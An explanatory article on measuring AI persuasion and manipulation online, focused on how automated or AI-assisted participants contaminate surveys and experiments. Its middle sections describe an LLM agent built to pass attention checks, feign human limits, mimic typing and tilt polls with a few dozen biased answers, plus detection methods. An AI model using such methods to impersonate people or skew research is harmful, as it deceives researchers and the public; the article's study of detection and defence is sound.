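# Measuring AI persuasion and deception online when the other participants may be automated

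## What a field measurement of AI influence assumes about its participants

In a field measurement of AI influence, an evaluator lets an AI system talk to people, or post among them, on a working online service and records whether those people change what they believe or do. The service may be a discussion forum, a social network, a survey panel or a crowdwork site, where researchers and companies pay strangers small sums for short tasks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that gets around the person's reasoning, and deception is the special case that deliberately causes a false belief.

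An argument persuades only if a reader changes their mind, so a field measurement of an AI's influence is also partly a measurement of its readers. Evaluators long assumed that those readers were human, but since 2025 researchers have disputed how safe that assumption is.

### Laboratory, simulation and field

The simplest tests have no human participant. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes APE, an evaluation framework that sets up a conversation between two models. The model under test plays the persuader, and the score reflects whether it tries to persuade, regardless of whether anyone would have been convinced. This spares human subjects from hearing arguments for serious crimes, and for some safety questions the attempt is what matters.

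Some evaluators test whether an attempt at persuasion works by having a second model play the user and react. One way to check how well that model stands in for a person is to use the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion, invite strangers to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that shifts their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took 3,016 pairs of replies, one with a delta and one without, and had eight language models judge each reply in the role of the original poster. The models' agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since another human might not predict a stranger's deltas very well either. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters,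 which suggests that they share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's.

Simulators also differ among themselves. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that when real chatbot users replied, they pushed back 20.5% of the time after the assistant challenged their position and 8.2% of the time after it endorsed their position. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations, while three others came close to the real users' pattern. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. It found the simulated users too cooperative and too seldom frustrated, which inflated the success rate of the AI agent under test. These results also bear on field tests, because an automated account on a forum is in effect a simulated user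 that no evaluator chose or checked.

A laboratory test uses human participants but controls nearly everything else. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants through crowdwork platforms in the UK, the US and India. Each participant rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either chatted with a model that had a covert goal or read slanted information cards. Afterwards, participants rated the belief again and made a choice about committing money. The researchers fixed the topic, the minimum length of the chat and the model's instructions.

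Researchers who pay their participants can't learn whether anybody would have had the same conversation unpaid. This is one reason for testing "in the wild", on live services among people who are there for their own purposes. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this property openness, meaning that the test runs among live users, services or platforms rather than in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the real thing). The general reason, given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that automated testing in controlled settings often overestimates how useful a system will be outside them.

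Some test settings are more open than others. A programme run by the US standards agency NIST has three levels of testing: model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and field testing of regular use, which takes place in what NIST calls "quasi-real world conditions". Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited registered voters by e-mail and paid them to use a custom-built chatbot for weeks, on whatever subjects they liked. This is much closer to ordinary life than a survey, but the researchers still knew whom they had invited, whereas an evaluator who posts on an open forum lacks even that information.

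Open tests give the evaluator less control. Kapoor and colleagues concede that such tests are hard to repeat and that the environment changes. In tests of influence, the evaluator also no longer decides who takes part. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a comparison of ways to experiment on social media, credits several designs with reaching "real users in natural context", but this is true only to the extent that the users are real.

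### The three roles, in an invented example

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model can persuade people to support a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. It finds 300 members of a local forum who oppose the charge and randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. Each person in the first group gets a reply from the model, each person in the second gets one from a hired human writer, and the third group gets no replies. A week later, the company polls everyone and finds that 16 people in the model's group now support the charge, compared with 12 in the writers' group and 4 in the group that got no replies.

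The lottery is random assignment, which spreads differences between opponents, such as how stubborn they are or whether they were already wavering, roughly evenly across the groups. The company can therefore attribute a later gap between the groups to the replies, allowing for chance, which matters less as the groups get larger.

The treatment effect of a reply is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes in its glossary, so the group without a reply provides an estimate of the second. In that group, 4% changed their minds. The model's effect is therefore 16% minus 4%, or 12 percentage points, and the writers' effect is 8 points. In relative terms, the change from 4% to 16% is a 300 percent increase. In the experiment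 by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved support by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of arguments slipped into everyday chats moved it by 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

The company in the example also counts upvotes from other forum members, 300 for the model's replies and 100 for the writers'. The model's counterparts, meaning everyone who interacts with it or is compared with it, now fill three roles. The 300 opponents are the targets, whose beliefs the model might change. The hired writers are the human comparators, against whom the company judges the model. The upvoters are the audience, whose reactions the company treats as evidence.

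Suppose that 25 of the targets in every group are accounts run by a program. If those accounts never change their answers, support comes to 12 in the model's group and 3 in the group without a reply, and the measured effect drops from 12 points to 9. If they agree with any reply they receive, the figures are 37 and 3, and the effect rises to 34 points. The measured effect changes even though the model is just as persuasive to people as before. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it only gives each group a similar share of programs. The comparison is still sound, but it now describes a mix of people and programs. Whether that is the population to study depends on the estimand, the exact quantity that the company set out to estimate.

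The fault is easier to miss when it involves the comparators. The hired writers are real, but they paste the forum thread into a chatbot and send back its output. Their replies now win over 16 people, and the company reports that its model only equals human writers, even though the chatbot wrote their replies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists a similar threat to a trial's validity: people in the control group use AI when they are supposed to work without it.

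Suppose 250 of the model's 300 upvotes come from automated accounts in the audience that favour long, tidy posts. Then only 50 people upvoted the model's replies, compared with 100 for the writers, and the ranking reverses. The automated votes don't affect the poll of the targets, so a study can be right about changed minds and badly wrong about popularity, or the reverse.

### Kinds of contamination

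Data meant to describe unaided people is contaminated when some participants are automated or AI-assisted. Contamination takes several forms, which differ in how much a person contributes to the answers.

Scripted bots are the oldest form of automated participant. They fill in forms by fixed rules, without understanding the page. In May 2020, health researchers at Rutgers University launched an online survey, hoping for 1,000 responses in three months, and received 1,251 in two days. Vice reported in *Academics Say Bots Keep Targeting Their Research on LGBTQ Health* that the researchers then found duplicates, and responses that had taken about 30 seconds for 50 questions. A script like this cannot weigh an argument, so it is useless as a target of persuasion, but it can still upvote posts effectively.

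AI-assisted counterparts are real people who have a large language model (LLM) write some or all of their replies. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) call this partial mediation in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. The motives they list range from translation and better phrasing to saving effort and earning more. A target who does this may still have read the argument and changed their mind, so their rating on a scale can be genuine even if their written answer is not. When the study needs the person's own writing, as it does from a human comparator, AI assistance leaves very little to measure.

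A participant can also open a study, have an AI agent complete all of it, and collect the payment. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model joined to a framework. The framework gives the model a representation of the survey page, the model produces answers and commands to click or type, and the framework carries these out in the browser. The team ran nine combinations of model and framework through the same survey, 40 times each. Three of them used freely downloadable models on the team's own computer and, once running, cost nothing but electricity. When a participant uses an agent this way, the account may belong to a real person who has passed an identity check, even though every answer comes from software.

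*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) criticises much of the literature for conflating an agent that completes one survey from a link a person supplied with an agent that holds a panel account on its own. The first is much easier. A managed panel keeps lasting participant accounts and monitors them over time, so an agent with no human behind it would need a credible account history and would have to complete repeated surveys without triggering checks on its device and behaviour. The distinction comes from survey research and fits forums less neatly, because a program can establish a lasting identity far more easily where an account requires only an e-mail address.

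The last kind, which Rilla, Werner and colleagues call spillover, involves no automation in the study. People who expect AI to be present may trust less, cooperate less or withhold information they would otherwise have disclosed. In the forum example, a member who mistakes the hired writer's reply for chatbot output might dismiss it unread, and the writers' score would fall although everyone involved was human. Spillover resembles a demand effect, in which respondents adjust their answers to what they guess the researcher hopes to find, but here they are guessing about the other participants. Detectors cannot pick up spillover because there is no machine text to find. Stricter controls against agents may make it worse by reminding honest participants that agents might be present.

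### From survey farms to language models

Worry about who answers online studies is older than chatbots. Psychologists took up Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork marketplace, around 2010, and by 2016 it supplied nearly half of the studies in their top journals, according to *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*. In the "bot crisis" of 2018, large numbers of its workers began failing basic quality checks. Researchers used "bot" loosely, both for form-filling software and for "click farms", where people rush through surveys for money. In 2022 two psychologists, Webb and Tangney, judged that less than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. Critics answered that bored humans fail attention checks too, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans,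 Not Bots*. Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, traced most of the bad data in four studies over five years to fraudulent users outside the United States. When shown pictures of things like an eggplant, 96% of the suspect respondents gave the Indian English name ("brinjal"), and some of them later appeared on video calls. (One of the team, Leib Litman, co-founded CloudResearch, a company that sells vetted participants.) Researchers could at least expect bad answers to look bad until language models began producing plausible ones after 2022. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions*, which surveyed people about the health effects of a long hangar fire in Tustin, California, found that the bots' answers to open questions were no longer nonsense, so the researchers could not use them to tell bots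 from people. By 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood had built an agent that could take a whole survey and evade the usual checks.

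## The view that online respondents can no longer be presumed human

Survey researchers have seldom verified that respondents are human. They presume that anyone who follows instructions, answers consistently and writes a sensible sentence on request is a person, because older scripts could do none of this. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, argues that this inference no longer works. Software can now produce coherent answers for a few cents, and most of the usual quality checks test for coherence.

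The paper appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and won one of the journal's annual prizes. In an announcement from his university, Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood says, "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people."

Westwood argues that a researcher with a finished dataset can't tell which rows came from people, so someone has to show that the respondents were human. This could be true even if nearly all of them were, and Westwood doesn't contend that automated respondents dominate survey panels. He told the Association for Psychological Science that the most common kind of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for the money. Evaluators of AI persuasion face the same problem whenever they recruit online. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, recruited through crowdwork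 platforms and measured changes of belief by changes in survey answers.

### An agent that passes the checks

Westwood's agent has two parts. One reads the survey page and enters answers at a human pace, and the other, a language model, chooses the answers. For each survey, the program draws a random persona with traits such as age, income, home state and party. The model answers as that person and keeps track of its earlier answers. Westwood typically ran a test on 300 personas with OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed, and he repeated some of the tests across nine models.

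The best-known result concerns attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them can answer correctly, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. Westwood collected 20 from the research literature and gave each to the agent 300 times. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, which surveys ask about to catch respondents who tick "yes" to everything.

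404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported the 99.8% as the rate at which the agent evaded detection. That overstates the result, because researchers designed attention checks to catch careless people, and careful people pass them too. The result does show that these questions cannot distinguish a program from an attentive human, which is a serious problem for anyone who relied on them to do so. The commentary *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* makes the similar point that existing safeguards date from a time when the main worry was human error.

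"Reverse shibboleths" come closer to a real test for machines. These are tasks that a language model can do easily but hardly any human respondent could, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly or writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN. A respondent who succeeds is probably a machine. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks. Its lowest rate was 88.3%, on a calculus problem, and most of its attempts came when it was using personas with postgraduate degrees. On another question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

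The agent's answers were also consistent with one another. Reported rent rose with income, and an 88-year-old persona with three children reported spending no time at children's sports events because her children had grown up. Some answers hinted that the respondent was not human. The agent got 74.8% of US state capitals right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for an ordinary respondent, and it never endorsed two items on a scale that measures appetite for chaos, perhaps because of the model's safety training.

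To save time, Westwood collected most of these answers by giving the questions directly to the model instead of using a survey page. This left out the part of the system that imitates human typing and mouse movements, though he demonstrated the complete process separately. The pass rates therefore show what the agent answered, but not whether a platform that records how answers are entered would have detected the agent.

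The study also did not compare the agent with a sample of people. Westwood acknowledges this and claims only that the answers are plausible enough to get past existing filters. *Just Be Human* (2026) shows what such a comparison can reveal. It rebuilt the answering part of Westwood's system, using 200 personas, to test its own detector. Of these personas, 84 chose "I don't know" at least once, while none of the humans in its data ever did. The paper removed the option because it would have made the agent trivial to spot. A fraudster could just as easily stop an agent from choosing "I don't know", but would first have to learn that people don't choose it.

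Westwood published the code that generates his agent's answers but withheld the scripts that enter them into survey pages, to prevent misuse. Rothschild and colleagues object that he withheld his code, so nobody can validate his central claims independently. They are only partly right, because outsiders can examine the agent's answers, though they can't readily check how it behaves on a live page.

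In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial browser agents on live pages, using an extended version of Westwood's prompt. Some of their detection tests examined typing, and others hid instructions in the page that only software would read. Westwood had not tried hidden instructions, although Dartmouth's announcement credits him with testing every detection method in use. When the agents worked alone, every survey they completed failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with 2.4% of surveys completed by people in person. When a human helped, one agent's failure rate fell to 67%.

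These were off-the-shelf agents without Westwood's imitation of human typing, so the result doesn't show how his complete system would have fared. It still counts against his strongest claim, made to the Association for Psychological Science, that detecting AI is "probably practically impossible" outside very narrow situations. Zhang and colleagues did it with a handful of well-chosen tests, at least when the agents' makers didn't know what the tests were.

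The largest gap in the evidence is that Westwood tested the agent on questions he gave it himself. He notes that an attacker would also have to create accounts and get panels to select them for surveys, but he attempted neither, so the study doesn't show that the agent could last in a managed panel.

### The price of a fake respondent

Westwood estimates that a program can complete a typical survey for about $0.05. The typical payment is $1.50, which leaves a profit of about $1.45 per survey, and the program can keep going without tiring. He argues that this could turn survey fraud from people clicking through forms for small sums into a business that grows with the number of accounts it controls. He also expects the cost to approach zero for anyone who runs a freely available model on their own machine.

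The five cents cover only the model, not the expense of getting an account that looks genuine, passing identity checks, or adapting an agent when a platform changes its defences. Zhang and colleagues give some idea of how much defences can add. They asked an expert with full knowledge of their tests to build an agent, and it was never detected on the tests it tried to pass. The agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people 8.2 minutes. Each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1, so anyone running the agent for the payment would lose money.

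Someone who wants to change a survey's result may not care about losing $5 on each response. Fifty-two fake responses would cost $2.60 at Westwood's price and about $324 at the price of the undetected agent. A political campaign or a foreign government could easily spend either sum, provided that it could get the accounts. Good detection therefore protects a survey much better against people who want to be paid than against people who want to change the result.

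### A few dozen answers in a national poll

To see what a politically motivated attacker could achieve, Westwood instructed the agent to favour one party. Without the instruction, 38.3% of personas preferred the Republican candidate in a hypothetical 2028 presidential race. The share rose to 97.3% when the instruction favoured Republicans and fell to 1% when it favoured Democrats. The personas still reported roughly the same mix of party membership, so a pollster who checked the sample's balance of Democrats and Republicans would have found nothing wrong.

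A sample made up entirely of such respondents would look absurd, but an attacker can flip a close poll with only a few. The added answers for the trailing candidate just have to outnumber the leader's margin. Suppose that in a poll of 1,600 people, 784 back one candidate and 768 back the other, a lead of 16 people, or one percentage point. Seventeen extra answers for the second candidate would reverse the result to 785 to 784, and would make up about 1% of the enlarged sample.

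Westwood did this calculation for seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents each, from the final week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 biased answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. In a poll of average size, that corresponds to a lead of roughly half a point to three points.

Chance could easily produce a half-point lead in a poll of that size, so Westwood also calculated how many fake answers would push the new leader beyond the margin of error, and got 55 to 97. He seems to have used the margin for a single candidate's share, about 2.5 points here. The margin for the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as wide, so exceeding it would take more fake answers, though still less than a tenth of the sample.

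Pollsters normally average several polls because random errors tend to cancel, but averaging does not cancel biased answers that all favor the same candidate. Westwood simulated a series of ten polls of 1,500 respondents each, with an attacker infiltrating five of them. Fewer than 30 biased answers in each of those five were enough to make a narrow lead in the average look like a tie. Thirty answers shift the gap between the candidates by about two points in one poll, too little to make that poll stand out, and by about one point in the average of all ten.

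All of this assumes that the fake respondents get into the sample. Westwood thinks the risk is highest for surveys that anyone can join, and that polls that recruit by postal address or random telephone dialling are probably immune.

Two-point distortions matter here because the leads are so small. If one candidate were 30 points ahead, nobody would care about 52 extra answers. The same holds for experiments on persuasion. Let *c* be the share of participants who are automated, *T* the effect of the AI's argument on people, and *B* its effect on the automated participants. The study then measures

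(1 − *c*)*T* + *cB*,

which differs from the effect on people by *c*(*B* − *T*).

The chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues provides two realistic values for *T*, 21 points for the openly persuasive conversation and 1 point for the eight weeks of covert arguments. If, as an illustration, 2% of the participants had been programs that always switched to the chatbot's side (*B* = 100 points), the first effect would have been measured as 22.6 points, which hardly changes the conclusion. The second would have been measured as about 3 points, three times its real size. If the programs had instead ignored the chatbot, the 1-point effect would have shrunk only to 0.98 points.

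A small share of automated answers does the most harm when the true effect is small and those answers lean in one direction. Careless people and crude scripts mostly answer at random, which tends to hide real effects. Westwood expects language models' answers to lean one way, partly because his agent could often guess what an experiment was meant to find and gave answers that fitted. Researchers also have little reason to question a false effect that matches their hypothesis.

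### From opinions to reaction times

In February 2026, PNAS published *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026), a letter that extended the worry beyond surveys. It examined a reaction-time experiment with 39 participants from Prolific, a large recruitment platform for research. In this kind of task, a cue hints at where a target will appear, and people respond to the target as fast as they can. Psychologists had considered such data safe because the timing depends on the limits of human perception and movement.

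Most human reaction times are quick, with a long tail of slow ones. People's times also vary more in conditions where they are slower on average, and slow responses tend to cluster as attention drifts. Van der Stigchel and colleagues simulated a bot with none of these features by drawing random times from a bell curve, and found that several participants resembled it. They called for routine screening of all online reaction-time data, including data in published papers.

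This evidence is thin. The simulated bot was a guess about how a bot would behave, and the letter contains no data from a real one. The suspicious features also did not all appear in the same participants. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggest that bots may differ in sophistication, but the participants with these features might equally be people with slightly unusual reaction times.

Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data alongside results from a similar offline task, concluded that the concerns were unfounded, and argued that building a bot for a single task would never be profitable. Van der Stigchel's group then conceded, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that their markers could not establish the presence of bots. But they maintained their warning and supported it with videos of bots performing three standard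 behavioural tasks. They had created these bots through prompting alone, which weakens the economic argument because such bots cost little to develop.

### Evidence from a working platform

Westwood's original paper offered only indirect evidence that agents were already answering surveys, such as a data-quality firm's estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent. That estimate covers all kinds of fraud. Westwood and Samuel Frederick went further in their published reply to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, *Empirical evidence that AI survey contamination is real and substantial*. According to Zhang and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick audited one platform and used typing speed and pasting to detect AI.

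Such an audit checks how text was entered. Somebody who composes a paragraph in a text box leaves a trail of keystrokes, with pauses and corrections. If the whole paragraph appears at once, it came from somewhere else, and a chatbot is now a likely source. But the audit can't show whether a person was there, because someone who reads the question, asks a chatbot and pastes its reply leaves much the same trace as a simple agent that fills in the whole survey. It would also probably miss an agent like Westwood's, which enters its text one key at a time. The audit is therefore better evidence that people use AI to help with their answers than that agents have replaced them.

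Rothschild and colleagues also criticise the audit because they see no indication that Westwood and Frederick took the established steps to discourage AI use before measuring it, so the share flagged is probably higher than a typical researcher would find after routine quality control. They add that the reply provides no questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis code, so nobody can tell how much of that share is an artefact of the method. PNAS rejected their manuscript. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, but the missing materials are a weakness regardless of these ties.

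Typing records can be a good measure when researchers test them on people first. The typing test that Zhang and colleagues used flagged none of the participants who took their survey in person. But their rule differs from Westwood and Frederick's and allows for innocent habits such as autocomplete, so this result doesn't show that the earlier audit also avoided false positives.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried at least once to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Copying a question does not prove that a participant used an LLM, since they may want to translate it. Some of the answers were stronger evidence, including one that contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

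Westwood doubts that anyone will be able to measure the number of agents exactly, because the best ones will escape detection. This makes his view hard to test, because a low count could mean either that agents are rare or that they evade the detector. Researchers can narrow this down by running known agents through the same detector. If it catches them all, a low count at least rules out large numbers of agents of that kind.

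Outsiders can verify a detector's results only if they have access to it. A study led by a Prolific employee reported in April 2026 that agents were rare on most platforms, but it relied on a tool that Prolific had built. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, objected in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and had not shared the tool with external researchers, so nobody else could verify the claim.

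## The view that the danger to managed panels is overstated

The Prolific study that Westwood criticised is the main evidence for a rival view. Supporters of this view accept that a program can complete a survey, but they doubt that many such programs have got into managed panels. They think careless or dishonest people spoil far more data than AI does. Several of them work for companies that sell access to survey participants, so they have unusually good data but also a reason to prefer the conclusion that panels are safe.

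### Thirteen samples from ten platforms

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) is a preregistered study led by Andrew Gordon, a behavioural scientist at Prolific. The team recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. They flagged 11–16% of respondents as automated on Mechanical Turk, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. Retraction Watch reported that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. By "companies" it seems to mean samples, since the preprint counts only ten platforms.

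The team's main detector, built by Prolific, looks for signs that software is operating the browser, so it works on any type of question. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes Prolific's validation test, in which five AI agents each completed a survey 25 times. Four ran on commercial systems (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity), and Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection. The detector flagged all 125 of these surveys and none of the 124 that people completed, but the test doesn't show how well it would detect other agents. Ordinary attention checks caught the agents only 32% of the time.

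Gordon doesn't think the flagged respondents on Mechanical Turk were language models. Their answers showed poor comprehension and contradicted one another. When the team ran three chatbots through the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. The flagged respondents looked much more like the scripts that have filled in online forms for decades.

The effect measured in a persuasion test depends on whether the automated participants are simple scripts or language models. Suppose an AI's argument moves people by 21 points, as the open conversation did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, and 16% of the participants are automated. If these are scripts whose answers don't depend on the argument, the study will measure an effect of 17.6 points. If they are language models that always switch to the AI's side, it will measure 33.6 points.

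However, some of the flagged respondents who gave poor answers could have been badly built AI agents rather than scripts. In Prolific's validation test, the agents passed 68% of the attention checks and people passed 86%, a gap that arose mainly because the agent built by Prolific's engineers kept failing them. On pairs of questions that should have had matching answers, people were consistent 85% of the time, while the agents ranged from 27% to 91%. The flagged group would also exclude any agent good enough to escape the detector, which would make automated respondents look cruder than they are.

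Gordon and his colleagues found that human respondents on direct panels, which recruit and keep their own participants, gave better answers than those on marketplaces, which pass on respondents from many suppliers. This gap was several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using AI to help them.

### Prolific's stake in the result

Prolific funded the study. Gordon and one other author work for the company, and a third used to advise it. But the academics on the team told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their work.

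The findings also help Prolific sell its direct panel. Its chief executive tells customers in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) that a respondent who meets a 90% quality threshold costs $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces, because so many of the marketplaces' cheaper respondents are unusable. Low flag rates save the company money too. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company gives researchers credit for further studies worth double the cost of any submission that the detector flags, but under these terms it owes nothing for an agent that the detector misses.

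None of this shows that the count is wrong. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who has studied the integrity of survey data and had no part in the study, called the study rigorous. But the company's interests make an independent check more important, and Westwood complains that outsiders can't carry one out. Researchers who recruit through Prolific can switch the detector on in their own studies, but they can see only whom it flags, not whom it misses. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, invites Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks. That would be useful, but a better test would let several outside teams try their own agents and publish whatever they found.

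Zhang and colleagues used different tests on seven platforms and got higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. The Association for Psychological Science gives the rates for three of the platforms as 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk did much the worst in both studies, but their results for the better panels differ. Part of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into an ordinary browser can fail a typing test without doing anything that Prolific's agent detector is meant to flag.

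Gordon's participants also had high approval ratings, meaning that earlier researchers had accepted their work. Many careful researchers set the same filter, so this is a reasonable way to study the responses they get. It is weaker evidence about the responses researchers get when they accept anyone.

### Passing one survey and keeping an account

The other main argument for this view rests on the distinction that Rothschild and colleagues, who include Gordon, draw between completing one survey and keeping a panel account for months. Litman compares the first to taking money from a piggy bank and the second to taking it from a bank vault. This argument doesn't depend on Prolific's detector.

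Platforms check each account's history and behaviour and also compare accounts with one another, so similarities could reveal that the same program runs a hundred accounts, even if each looks human on its own. Gordon adds that platforms allow one account per person and limit the number of studies offered to each. This makes it hard to earn much from surveys that pay a dollar or two, and a fraudster who gets caught loses both the earnings and the account.

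Selecting respondents at random from a large panel could help protect a poll, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a pollster draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 200,000, about the size Bradley gives for Prolific's. Westwood's upper figure for reversing a lead was 52 biased answers, or 3.25% of that sample. To expect 52 places in the sample, an attacker would have to control the same share of the panel, or 6,500 accounts. The number would be smaller if the pollster wanted only one kind of person, or if places went to whoever responded first, since a program can respond at any hour. Even so, the attacker would need far more than 52 accounts and would have to keep all of them looking human.

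Rothschild and colleagues want researchers who warn of AI contamination to say whether they have measured AI-assisted people, agents completing single surveys, or agents holding panel accounts. They also want a benchmark showing how much AI use remains after a researcher has taken routine precautions. Finally, they ask for reproducible field evidence that agents can keep their accounts under a platform's scrutiny, without leaving detectable anomalies, in numbers large enough to change a study's findings.

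This is a fair standard for anyone who claims that agents have already overrun the panels. It is hard for outsiders to meet, because running the experiment without the platforms' consent would put fake answers into other people's research. Gordon's preprint doesn't fully meet it either, since nobody can reproduce the count without access to Prolific's detector.

The argument is also weaker against a fraudster who doesn't need to build an account. Someone who has been on a panel for several years already has a verified identity and a good record, and could start handing surveys to an agent at any time. Other people rent or buy accounts. Litman found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale, and his colleague Moss, in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, describes Americans who rent their accounts to people abroad and split the income. A platform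 that checks devices may notice when someone new takes over an account, but it has less evidence to work with when the same person keeps using the same laptop.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the best evidence on what established participants do. Workers on one research platform who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their chat histories, which Guntuku matched with the platform's records of 712,930 submissions. They had used AI on 1% of these submissions, and the share had not detectably risen in more than three years. Although 68% of the workers had used AI on a study at least once, most did so rarely, and 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

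This evidence supports the view that good panels are fairly sound, and it avoids the usual arguments about what a detector misses. But the histories cover only ChatGPT, so they would not show an agent running on another company's model. The workers who relied on AI most may also have been the least willing to donate their histories.

Guntuku also found weaknesses in the platform's safeguards. Researchers nearly always paid for AI-assisted work, even when their instructions prohibited AI, and approved it about as often as unassisted work. A high approval rating is therefore weak evidence that a participant works unaided. Half of the assisted submissions involved fixed-format answers, which the platform's detector for open-ended text does not examine. Persuasion experiments usually rely on such answers, including the belief ratings that Akbulut and colleagues used.

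### People who look like bots

Litman's confidence that people are the larger problem goes back to the 2018 scare over Mechanical Turk. For *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman invited 560 workers who had sent most of their work through server farms, data centres that can hide a user's real location. They compared the more than 140 who took part with 100 other workers.

The suspect workers gave poor answers, but they didn't behave like scripts. The survey contained a honeypot, a second form that people can't see and a script will fill in, and none of them filled it in. 89% of them gave the Indian name for an eggplant, as did the suspect respondents in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, while 95% of the other workers gave the American one. Their guesses at the height of Mount Everest shifted towards a number mentioned just before, as people's guesses generally do. They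 also took nearly twice as long as the other workers, which is odd for a program meant to earn money quickly but natural for someone reading in a second language.

CloudResearch later offered suspect participants $25 for a video call. On the first call, Moss saw several men in a dimly lit room full of computers. They spoke too little English for a conversation, so they typed instead. The next day Moss invited a different participant, and the same men appeared and waved. The company later held hundreds of these interviews and found people who worked alone, organised groups that took surveys on several platforms, and a family that shared one account and saw nothing wrong with it.

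The interviews show that people were behind many of the suspect accounts. They are weaker evidence that bots were rare, because nobody would have joined a call from a fully automated account, and a person who did join might still have used software to answer the surveys. Some of the 2018 tests are also less reliable at detecting bots now. Language models often show the same anchoring effect as people, and an agent that works from an image of the page would not see a hidden form.

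CloudResearch earns its money by screening out bad participants, but evidence from elsewhere also supports its basic point. Mercer (2026) of the Pew Research Center found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, though no single method solved the problem reliably.

Human participants can produce a large amount of bad data. Of roughly 165,000 Mechanical Turk participants that CloudResearch had vetted, 65,000 gave junk data. Many of the people it interviewed tended to answer "yes" to any survey question, even about impossible events. In a persuasion experiment, such a person would agree with a claim both before and after the AI argued for it, so the AI would seem to have had no effect. A study of American voters would also measure the wrong population if some of its participants were people living in India.

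Since 2022, this kind of fraud has become harder to separate from AI. In *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, Moss reports that click-farm workers with little English now use language models to write fluent answers to open questions, which used to be one of the best ways to catch them. In *Bots, Cyborgs, Zombies, and Humans*, Robinson of CloudResearch describes a detector that gives people and autonomous agents clearly separate scores, but people who rely on AI or barely pay attention have begun to score between the two groups.

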